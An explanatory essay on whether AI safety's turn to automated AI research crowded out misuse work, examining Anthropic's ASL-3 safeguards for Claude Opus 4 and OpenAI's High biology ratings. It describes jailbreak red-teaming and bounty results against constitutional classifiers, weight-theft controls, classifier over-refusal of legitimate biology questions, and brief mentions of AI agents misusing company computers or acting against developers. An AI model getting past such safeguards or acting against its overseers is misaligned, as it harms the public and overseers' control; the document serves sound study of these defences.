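# Biological and cyber misuse safeguards of 2025, and whether AI safety's turn to automated AI research crowded misuse out

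## What does it mean to say that misuse was crowded out?

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and what developers and governments can do to prevent it. Part of the field works on misuse, where people use an AI system to cause harm, for example by making a pathogen or breaking into a company's network. Another part works on misalignment, where the system itself acts against its developers' wishes. From 2024 on, much of the field's planning came to centre on automated AI research, where AI systems do the work of building and improving AI systems. This could speed up AI progress.

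"Crowding out" is a term from economics. In AI safety, it would mean that attention to automated AI research took priority, people or money away from other risks, here misuse. In 2025, biological misuse triggered the strictest safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, had so far deployed. Both companies also reported that criminals and states were using their models for hacking. The safeguards could show that misuse remained a priority, or only that it was easier to turn into a test with a pass mark and a safeguard that an engineer can switch on.

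### Misuse and uplift

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo gave the usual definitions: in misuse, people do harm with the help of AI systems, and in misalignment, the systems choose to do harm on their own. He then suggested, as a provocation, that the field should drop the distinction.

Google DeepMind has described the danger of automated AI research as "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", a passage quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). A count of a company's "misuse work" therefore depends on whether the company includes its work on automated AI research in that category. The misuse that could have been crowded out is the narrower kind, by people who want to break into computers or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN)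 weapons.

A model's uplift is how much better such a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. A chatbot that recites a textbook page gives almost no uplift, because a search engine finds the same page. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, has explained why a good assistant might still be more dangerous than a search engine. The internet is full of contradictory information, and a web page cannot help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A sufficiently advanced model could point to the reliable source, supply the practical know-how that nobody writes down, and interpret the reader's data on the spot.

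Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. A model may help a novice a lot without giving a professional weapons scientist any new information, and a later model may help the professional too. Researchers can measure the novice's gain by giving one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then comparing how far each gets. These trials are slow and expensive, and nobody can run the full experiment because it would produce a weapon.

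### Why automated AI research became a central concern

The worry about automated AI research rests on a feedback loop, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems that are good at AI research act as extra researchers and build better AI systems, which then act as still more and better researchers. If the loop runs fast enough, it could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which years of advances arrive in months or less.

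Whether the loop takes off or fizzles depends largely on what economists of innovation call the returns to research effort, written *r*. New ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so each round of progress takes more research labour than the last. Once AI systems do all the research, progress also adds to the supply of labour. If *r* is below 1, the added labour doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress keeps a steady pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, with full automation and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

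Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are far from certain. The estimates of *r* come from limited data. Computing power could also hold the loop back. If experiments need proportionally more of it as the largest training runs grow, the limited evidence suggests that software advances alone cannot produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues also judge that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level that would set one off. But AI systems now do more of the research. By Anthropic's own count, which they cite, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 while people supervised it only at a high level, up from 1% in March.

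Safety planners had taken up the subject well before those figures. In 2024 international scientists called for a "red line" against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues, reporting in April 2025 on a workshop of 20 experts, tried to say what such approval would require in practice, and noted that several developers had already written the risk into their safety policies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and other organizations. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. By September 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio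 had helped write the Chan paper, which urged governments to treat preparation as an urgent priority.

The interview figure of 20 out of 25 is good evidence about the circle of people Field and colleagues recruited from, but much weaker evidence about AI researchers at large. They invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten more through personal contacts and referrals. People who have already thought hard about a danger are more likely to rank it high.

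In 18 of the 25 interview transcripts, the researcher treated automated AI research as something that amplifies every other AI risk. "It just speeds up other threat models," one participant said. Misuse is one of those threat models, and several papers explain the connection. Clymer and colleagues warn of an "adaptation lag", in which governments fail to notice new weapons-related or hacking abilities until it is late to respond. They also warn that thieves could steal a model that can then go on improving itself. Chan and colleagues add that the lag would hit biology harder than computer security. AI could speed up both attack and defence in cyberspace, since both are mostly digital. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person.

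Some dangers are specific to automated AI research, and the clearest is the difficulty of human oversight. Lermen (2026) roughly estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that ten thousand automated researchers, each producing a thousand tokens (word fragments) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read roughly a hundred million words a day, or about one part in ten thousand of that output. Lermen also expects automation to speed up dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks and CBRN, more than research on keeping AI systems under control, because abilities are easier to score.

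A planner who accepts all this can work full time on automated AI research and sincerely deny having abandoned misuse, since slowing or supervising that research would also delay the worst misuse. That defence is incomplete. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect AI agents that misuse the company's computers, tell their home governments about catastrophic risks, and secure their software against theft. Preventing theft does help with misuse, because a stolen model runs without its owner's safeguards, and warning governments helps too. But none of the four measures stops a customer from getting a public chatbot's help with a pathogen. That takes separate work, and the claim that misuse was crowded out is about whether enough people did it.

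### How a voluntary safety framework directs effort

Much of the evidence comes from the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework, and both are voluntary. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the underlying idea as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

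The company first writes down a capability threshold, such as a level of biological skill that could help someone make a dangerous weapon, and then tests each new model against it. If the model falls clearly short, which is called a rule-out, the company can release it with ordinary protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add stronger safeguards. These may include classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts and answers and block a defined class of harmful content. They may also include tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Often the tests don't settle whether a model has reached the threshold, and the company can then apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did so in May 2025, and OpenAI used similar reasoning when it began to rate models High in biology.

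Nobody outside the company enforces any of this. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the research organization METR devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains why they can work anyway in a personal essay, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He calls a good policy a "forcing function" because once a company has publicly presented a safeguard as part of safe development, failing to deliver it is embarrassing, and people across the company will go out of their way to avoid that.

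His example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model past its restrictions. Anthropic had to build a classifier, and other teams had to fit it into the systems that serve customers and keep its running costs low. People also had to handle complaints when it blocked innocent work, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partner companies selling access to the model ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's defence would not have become as robust without something very much like the RSP.

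If he is right, a framework influences a company's priorities as well as recording them, because it draws labour towards risks that have a clear threshold and a safeguard staff can build. It can also distort judgement about whether a threshold has been crossed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, relays Anthropic's own concern that very burdensome requirements gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. Both effects make it risky to infer a company's priorities from the safeguards it has activated. This matters more because Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for both automated AI research and CBRN weapons, so the two concerns compete within a single document.

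### Three versions of the claim

People can mean quite different things by crowding out, and a fact that sinks one version may leave another untouched.

The strong version of the claim is that companies, funders or researchers cut misuse work, or let it stall, because automated AI research took priority. This version is the easiest to check. If it were true, misuse teams would shrink, companies would stop testing new models for biological and hacking skills, threat reports on malicious users would stop appearing, and companies would add no new safeguards when models reached misuse thresholds. A company building its most demanding safeguards to date against biological misuse is hard to reconcile with this version, at least for that company and that year.

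On the relative version of the claim, misuse work grew while its share of attention fell. Suppose a company has 40 safety staff, 10 of them on misuse, and two years later has 120, with 20 on misuse. The misuse team has doubled, but its share of safety staff has dropped from a quarter to a sixth. Evidence of new safeguards therefore cannot refute this version. Testing it requires a total to measure misuse work against, such as all safety staff, all safety spending, all papers, or all the time executives spend on risk. Companies seldom publish these figures. Even a proven fall wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong, because misuse's share ought to fall if the other risk is growing faster.

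The marginal version of the claim is that new misuse problems go unaddressed, though someone could take them on, because the people and money are committed to automated AI research. This can be true even while misuse budgets rise every year. If it is true, there should be known misuse problems with an obvious next step that no one is taking. Showing that automated AI research is the cause is much harder. A problem might be neglected because it is too difficult, because no company stands to gain from solving it, or because a government cut the budget. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that capabilities in AI and biology are still outpacing governance, and that reductions in US government research funding are starting to take effect. Such cuts could leave the same gap as many researchers moving to another topic.

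### Who has made these claims

No prominent author appears to have made the strong version of the claim that misuse was crowded out. Those who come closest are mostly comparing other things.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, wrote in *Ajeya's Quick takes* in October 2025 that a number of generalists should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She put existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but biosecurity seemed to her "a lot more neglected", with plenty of straightforward work to do. Her point about neglect is close to the relative version, but her argument is closer to the marginal one because it concerns where the next person can do the most good. However, she was comparing all of AI safety with all of biosecurity, and did not claim that automated AI research in particular had drawn people away from AI misuse.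 *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum thread that grew out of posts by Tyler John, contains a similar appeal for more people. One commenter there considers physical defences, such as protective equipment and germicidal light, the most urgent gap, and no AI company's framework covers them.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who also works on AI governance, makes a broader criticism of the field. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), he argued that the AI safety community puts too much weight on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems serve their operators' intentions. Perfect alignment would not stop operators with bad intentions, and Casper thinks it could even make misuse worse. He compares this to nuclear technology, which remains dangerous even though the bombs do exactly what their owners want. By 2026 he had gone further, telling Liron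 Shapira on *Doom Debates* that he would probably press a button to halt several lines of alignment research, including automated alignment research.

That makes him the nearest thing to a critic who says that the field's favourite problem displaced more likely ones. But the problems he considers likely include more than misuse. For every AI catastrophe that strikes a well-meaning developer who followed best practice, he expects 10 or 100 caused by people who were careless or meant harm, and the incidents he cites from 2025 include carelessness by developers. He wants stronger institutions, with biological safeguards as at most a small part of the programme.

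Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Casper's essay that the two kinds of work are not zero-sum. One group can invent better containment for dangerous laboratories while another campaigns to make laboratories use it. He also doubted that the supposed imbalance exists, pointing to organizations that had moved towards governance, though he admitted he did not know the actual spending ratios. His objection applies to any crowding-out claim, and it is about half right. A growing field can add people to every kind of work at once, but an individual engineer, or a team in the month before a release, has limited time to divide between them.

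Other writers have made something like the reverse complaint, that misuse got the attention and misalignment lost out. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post from about August 2025 on the blog AI Lab Watch, examines the biological safeguards of four developers. It calls misuse through a company's own service "relatively unimportant" next to misalignment and the theft of model weights, and judges the companies "much less on track" on both. The post explains the difference by saying that misuse is much easier to prevent, and does not say that work on misuse caused the lag elsewhere. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly describes policymakers as increasingly aware of misuse and less aware of misalignment.

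Karnofsky comes closest to the reverse claim, that misuse work crowded out other safety work, because he was unsure whether the jailbreak defences were "worth all of the energy and prioritization" they received. He does not place AI help for novice weapon-makers among the very highest stakes. More generally, he worried that safety staff could be diverted from their top priorities to complying with the policy. His doubts carry some weight because he watched the work being done, but he reached no conclusion and did not say that misalignment research lost out.

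In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (*The New York Times*, September 2026), Dustin Volz wrote that biological misuse "has gained less attention as an existential risk of AI" than catastrophic cyberattacks or AI agents that fail to align with human intentions. He suggested this was partly because past examples had generally come from research settings rather than the real world. He gave no count of articles, staff or money, and he did not mention automated AI research as a cause. Cyberattacks are largely misuse too, so on his account some of the attention that biology missed may have gone to a different kind of misuse.

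Less public attention also doesn't mean that a company gives misuse low priority. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report on the same announcement, McPhillips noted that Anthropic considers biological misuse one of the "most serious risks". The announcement included five real-world cases of the kind Volz had found scarce, although Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists involved meant any harm.

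## Why did Anthropic activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes a deployment standard that makes the model harder for customers to misuse and a security standard that makes its weights harder to steal. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, the baseline for all the company's earlier models.

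Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without claiming that the model was dangerous enough to need it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on tests, risks and safeguards that it published with the two models, says the company could not "clearly rule out" the need for ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, gave the same account in Billy Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (*TIME*, May 2025): "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

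Anthropic made part of the decision before the tests. It explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before the policy required them, and it expected to need practice in running them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to start early, because the RSP barred it from releasing a model that had crossed the threshold until the safeguards existed, and a late start could have delayed a product. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo earlier that month.

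So Anthropic was building defences against biological misuse well before it had a model that clearly needed them, in the same months that automated AI research was becoming the field's central concern.

### What the threshold measures

A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic focused on the biological weapons with the largest consequences, such as those that could start a pandemic.

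Anthropic compares that help with what the tools available in 2023 could provide. By 2025 a would-be attacker could also use other companies' chatbots, and a comparison with those would have made Opus 4's contribution look smaller. With a fixed baseline, a developer can't excuse each new model by saying the last one was nearly as dangerous.

Most of Anthropic's tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not that it has one, because a model that does well may still fall short of what a real attacker needs. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold requires consistent success on harder tests, usually trials with human participants. These trials are slow, so a model can start passing the quicker tests long before researchers know whether it has crossed the threshold. Opus 4 had reached that stage, so Anthropic released it under ASL-3 while it continued investigating, and kept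 the option of returning to ASL-2 if the results allowed.

Before it could do that, the company also had to rule out the next level, ASL-4, which for biology concerns models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. An outside biosecurity expert spent two days assessing this and found Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards, far below the ASL-4 threshold. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team put all the results into a report, a separate internal team criticized it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

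### The evidence on Opus 4

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. Other groups also had a Claude model, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

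The internet group averaged 25% ± 13%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. The ratio between them, 2.53, is the uplift. Participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70. In the previous round, the uplift with Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53.

Before the trial, Anthropic had judged that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5, or a raw score of 80%, would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

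That reading is sensible because the trial was small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been nearly 2.9, and one participant scoring 30 points lower in a group of ten would have made that difference. A slightly stronger internet group would likewise have made Opus 4 look safer. The upper mark was also odd, because with the internet group at 25%, a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125%. The model could reach that mark only through the raw score of 80%.

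Every participant in the trial made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. Anthropic also describes written planning as a much weaker proxy for making a weapon, which also takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. Experts disagree about how big an obstacle the laboratory skill is, and Anthropic was funding longer studies to find out. It estimated real-world uplift with a probabilistic model rather than from direct observation.

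In two further tests, the models used software tools to work on their own through long virology tasks that combined planning with laboratory protocols. Anthropic decided that a score below 0.5 could rule a model out and a score above 0.8 would count towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.720 on the other, which is in the uncertain range between the two thresholds.

Both scores are based on the model's best work over five attempts, which makes them generous, because a novice with five different answers may not know which one is right. Anthropic gave this reason for preferring the average score on another of its biology tests.

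Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the same tasks. Both scores are above the rule-out mark, but Anthropic still decided that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. One reason was Sonnet 4's much smaller uplift in the planning trial, although that trial used an early version that was probably weaker than the final model. The marks informed the decision, but Anthropic also had to weigh the results against each other.

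The experts' impressions seem to have influenced the decision considerably. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists red-teamed the models for three days, questioning them as an adversary might. They had no numerical threshold and reported on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase the risk. They judged that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 showed some improvement but too little to matter. Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Both models still made errors serious enough to stop many attackers.

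Other tests were less alarming or no longer useful. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts' answers on 17, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. The two previous Claude models had each beaten them on 18. This is the clearest evidence against Opus 4 being a leap forward, though Anthropic had little confidence in the test because scores varied with the human graders. On general laboratory questions, Opus 4 matched or beat people in three of four categories but did much worse at reading scientific figures, so it missed the threshold, which required matching people in all four.

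A test of virology questions with images was saturated, meaning it no longer distinguished between models. Human experts average 22.1% on it, and Sonnet 3.7 had already scored higher. A saturated test can't rule out that a new model is dangerous or show how much more dangerous one model is than another.

These results support Anthropic's modest claim much better than they would support a finding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The Stack, a technology news site, concluded from the system card that the risks remained low, and wondered about the marketing value of such warnings. It pointed to pathogen-analysis tests in which models could find some of the answers in published literature, but those tests concerned ASL-4, which Anthropic agreed was far off. A precaution can also make sense when the risk is low, if the possible harm is very large. In his interview with Perrigo, Kaplan compared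 the 10 or 100 people a terrorist might ordinarily kill with the millions who died of COVID.

### How the company interpreted its own standard

The RSP required safeguards that would make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that this could be read strictly, as requiring the company to guard against every path to harm or stop every attempt. Anthropic chose a looser reading, under which it would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way.

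Anthropic reasoned that a novice who wants a weapon of this kind would need guidance for weeks or months, over dozens of questions. Because the model refuses such questions by default, the novice would need a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in the field and leaves the answers accurate and detailed. Such jailbreaks were easy to find and use before ASL-3, and Anthropic concluded that making them rare would remove the most obvious route to catastrophe.

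The assumption about time is the weak point, because someone might get a good plan out of the model in an afternoon and carry it out alone. Anthropic concedes that it can't be confident how likely this is, and that its protection is weaker when a small amount of help is enough. It excluded such cases from its main analysis. The planning trial with Opus 4 lasted no more than two days, so the model can evidently provide a fair amount of uplift in planning quickly.

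### How the safeguards work

The main barrier is a pair of classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic developed the method.

Staff begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. An early version for chemistry allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals. For Opus 4, Anthropic used three categories: forbidden uses, clearly permissible ones, and uses that might be legitimate but come close to the threat. A language model then writes many example questions and answers for each category. Software translates and paraphrases these, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers will recognize disguised forbidden requests. Engineers train the classifiers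 on the examples. If a new threat appears, they can add it to the list and repeat the process.

The output classifier described by Sharma and colleagues checks the model's answer while it is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Training penalizes wrong estimates at every position in the text, so the classifier learns to recognize harmful answers early. Because a single high estimate ends the answer, the researchers also tried training on the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one, and found that this worked better.

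Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than a commercial product could. They then built a less strict version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human test results therefore come from the prototype and the acceptable refusal rate from the later version, and neither system was the one that guarded Opus 4.

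A later public challenge had more mixed results. Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by earlier classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the first question, four extracted answers to all eight. They needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. That much work is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but the four successes show that universal jailbreaks still existed.

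Anthropic warned that the classifiers for Opus 4 might be weaker, because they were smaller and it wanted fewer false alarms. Its automated tests gave some reassurance, as the new system blocked 98.3% of the attacks collected from the earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the strict prototype. But Anthropic already knew about these attacks, and a determined attacker would look for new ones.

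The most informative check was another uplift trial. Twenty-four people with science backgrounds but no biology experience had to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a protected model and a working jailbreak that an expert had found. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with internet search, even though they had an extra day because of technical problems. Those with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers vaguer or less accurate, and in this trial the loss of quality seems to have cancelled the benefit of using the model. The trial tested only one jailbreak and its groups were small, and Anthropic cautions against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

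Anthropic has other measures for when the classifiers fail, as they sometimes will. Slower, more powerful classifiers review past conversations. They can't interrupt a conversation in progress, but they can be more accurate, and they help Anthropic measure how often harmful answers get through and how often it blocks harmless ones. A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

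When someone finds a jailbreak, a language model generates many variations on it, and engineers train a new classifier on them. In an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, Anthropic trained a classifier on the older half of the attacks and cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30–40 minutes, though checking and deploying it could take days.

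With these safeguards in place, Anthropic expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. The upper end is about 70 days a year. Anthropic could accept this only because it believed an attacker would need help for weeks on end, so its case depends heavily on that assumption.

Some legitimate scientists need the answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt an organization after manually checking that it is genuine, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules in the past. The exemption covers only certain blocks, and monitoring continues. Exemptions create a new risk that an attacker could steal an exempt customer's credentials, which is one reason for watching the black markets.

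### Protecting the weights

None of these barriers would stop someone who had stolen the weights, so the security half of ASL-3 added more than 100 new controls, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access is temporary. Company laptops run only approved software.

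One control that Anthropic considers more unusual limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the weights of a large model take up a great deal of space. If they filled a trillion bytes, for example, and data could leave at a million bytes a second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, leaving time to detect the theft. The limits in May 2025 were preliminary, and the company hoped to tighten them until even an intruder with deep access would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

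The standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not by a state that specifically targets Anthropic. According to Perrigo, the company still considered itself vulnerable to attackers at that level.

Anthropic counted 5.2% of its employees as working in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had anticipated in its policy. That figure doesn't show how much labour went to preventing misuse, because security staff also protect customer data and trade secrets. Anthropic also wanted the same protections in place as its models approached a checkpoint for autonomous software work, so part of the effort addressed its concern about automated AI research.

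### A deliberately narrow target

At launch the classifiers blocked only material related to biological weapons. The threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic was considering extending the classifiers to some of these. Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, but "we're not trying to block every single one of those misuses." Anthropic also did not try to stop people from extracting single facts that anyone can look up, or to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions.

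In pre-release tests, the classifiers blocked everything from one of Anthropic's own biology trials, but only 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and 72.3% of those in the virology test. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% on either set, because both exclude the most dangerous questions.

With a narrow target, fewer ordinary users run into the safeguards and fewer hobbyists have a reason to look for ways around them. But it also means that the strictest safeguards Anthropic had ever deployed added no protection against most kinds of misuse, including hacking.

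### The charge of retreat

A commentary on the security and law site Lawfare credited Anthropic with setting "a reasonably high bar" for handling such a model. It added that another developer might already have an equally capable model without having announced it.

In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) accused the company of breaking a promise, made in its 2023 policy, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic was now treating a model as ASL-3, and Lovely could find no public definition of ASL-4 in the current policy.

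A spokesperson answered that the 2023 version was "outdated". A revision in October 2024 had changed the levels so that they referred to sets of safeguards and no longer had to be defined in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that the current policy does state the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but still objected that the policy lacked the specific tests for early warning of ASL-4 that Anthropic had also promised in 2023. He also objected that the main list of revisions on Anthropic's website didn't mention the change, so readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it.

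Lovely's narrower complaint has some merit. Anthropic tested Opus 4 for ASL-4 abilities and published the results, but it called its thinking about that level preliminary, and at least one of the biology tests had no clear pass mark. So Anthropic had early-warning tests in practice, but it could change them from one model to the next more quietly than it could have changed a written commitment.

One reader of Lovely's article wondered whether the promise applied yet, because Anthropic had never concluded that Opus 4 reached the threshold. The wording may support that reading, but it would make a poor rule, because a company could put off its next obligation indefinitely by never finishing its assessment.

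Another reader raised a change that Lovely came to think more significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It removed "sophisticated insiders" from the people the security standard must protect against. The term covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic describes the revision as minor.

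That description is hard to accept without more information, because the company relaxed a requirement and declared a week later that it had met the standard. How much it relaxed the requirement depends on how many employees have such access or could ask for it. If the number is very small, the change may well be minor, and the rule about a second person's approval gives some protection against those few. If it is a large share of the technical staff, the standard no longer covers one of the likelier ways a model could be stolen.

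Both complaints show that Anthropic could adjust its obligations shortly before they came due, so meeting its own standard is weaker evidence of effort than the safeguards themselves. Neither suggests that Anthropic had lost interest in biological misuse.

### What the protections cost, and whether they lasted

Running classifiers alongside every conversation takes computing power because they are language models too. The milder system built by Sharma and colleagues increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. For Opus 4, Anthropic said only that the extra computing would be "moderate" and that false alarms would affect a narrow range of requests.

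Working biologists were much more likely to meet a refusal than the average over all traffic implies. When Anthropic retrained a classifier against new jailbreaks, its false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Those questions are far from typical traffic, and Anthropic expected to lower the rate by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

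The safeguards' computing overhead and refusals of harmless requests then fell sharply. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a two-stage system. A detector that needs very little computation reads signals the model already produces internally, and passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic estimated that the system would add about 1% to the computation Opus 4 requires. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and no one had found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

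That month of use was on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later 2025 model. Anthropic had released its predecessor, Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, so it had now extended the classifiers, ASL-3's central deployment safeguard, beyond Opus 4 to its less expensive line. The classifiers are only one part of ASL-3, so their presence doesn't prove that every later 2025 model was released under the full standard. But Anthropic kept investing in the protections even though it had reserved the right to switch them off. GovAI notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

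## Why did OpenAI rate its models High in biology?

On 18 June 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach a level of biological ability that it calls High. The company wrote that it would not "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

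A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user, and treated it as High. On 7 August it did the same with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged both times that it had not shown the model was dangerous enough for the rating.

### What High means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) rates a model High in biology if it can meaningfully help "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so almost everything a modern chatbot adds counts towards the threshold. Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline, so a little less counts.

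The level above High is Critical. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment, with no human involved. OpenAI promises to halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI can keep developing a model it rates High, but it may not release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI warned in June that the process could mean delaying a release or switching off features, "even if it disappoints users."

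### Small steps that add up

OpenAI admits in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacks "definitive evidence" that the agent could give a novice real help in causing severe biological harm. It rated the agent High because its earlier models were already close to that threshold and the agent was a little better. OpenAI believed that recent improvements, though each might look minor in isolation, could together push a model over the threshold.

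Suppose a model would give novices meaningful help once it scored 100 on some ideal test, and a company's successive models score 84, 89, 94, 99 and 104. A company that compared each model only with the one before would see the last step as just another five-point gain, even though it took the score past 100.

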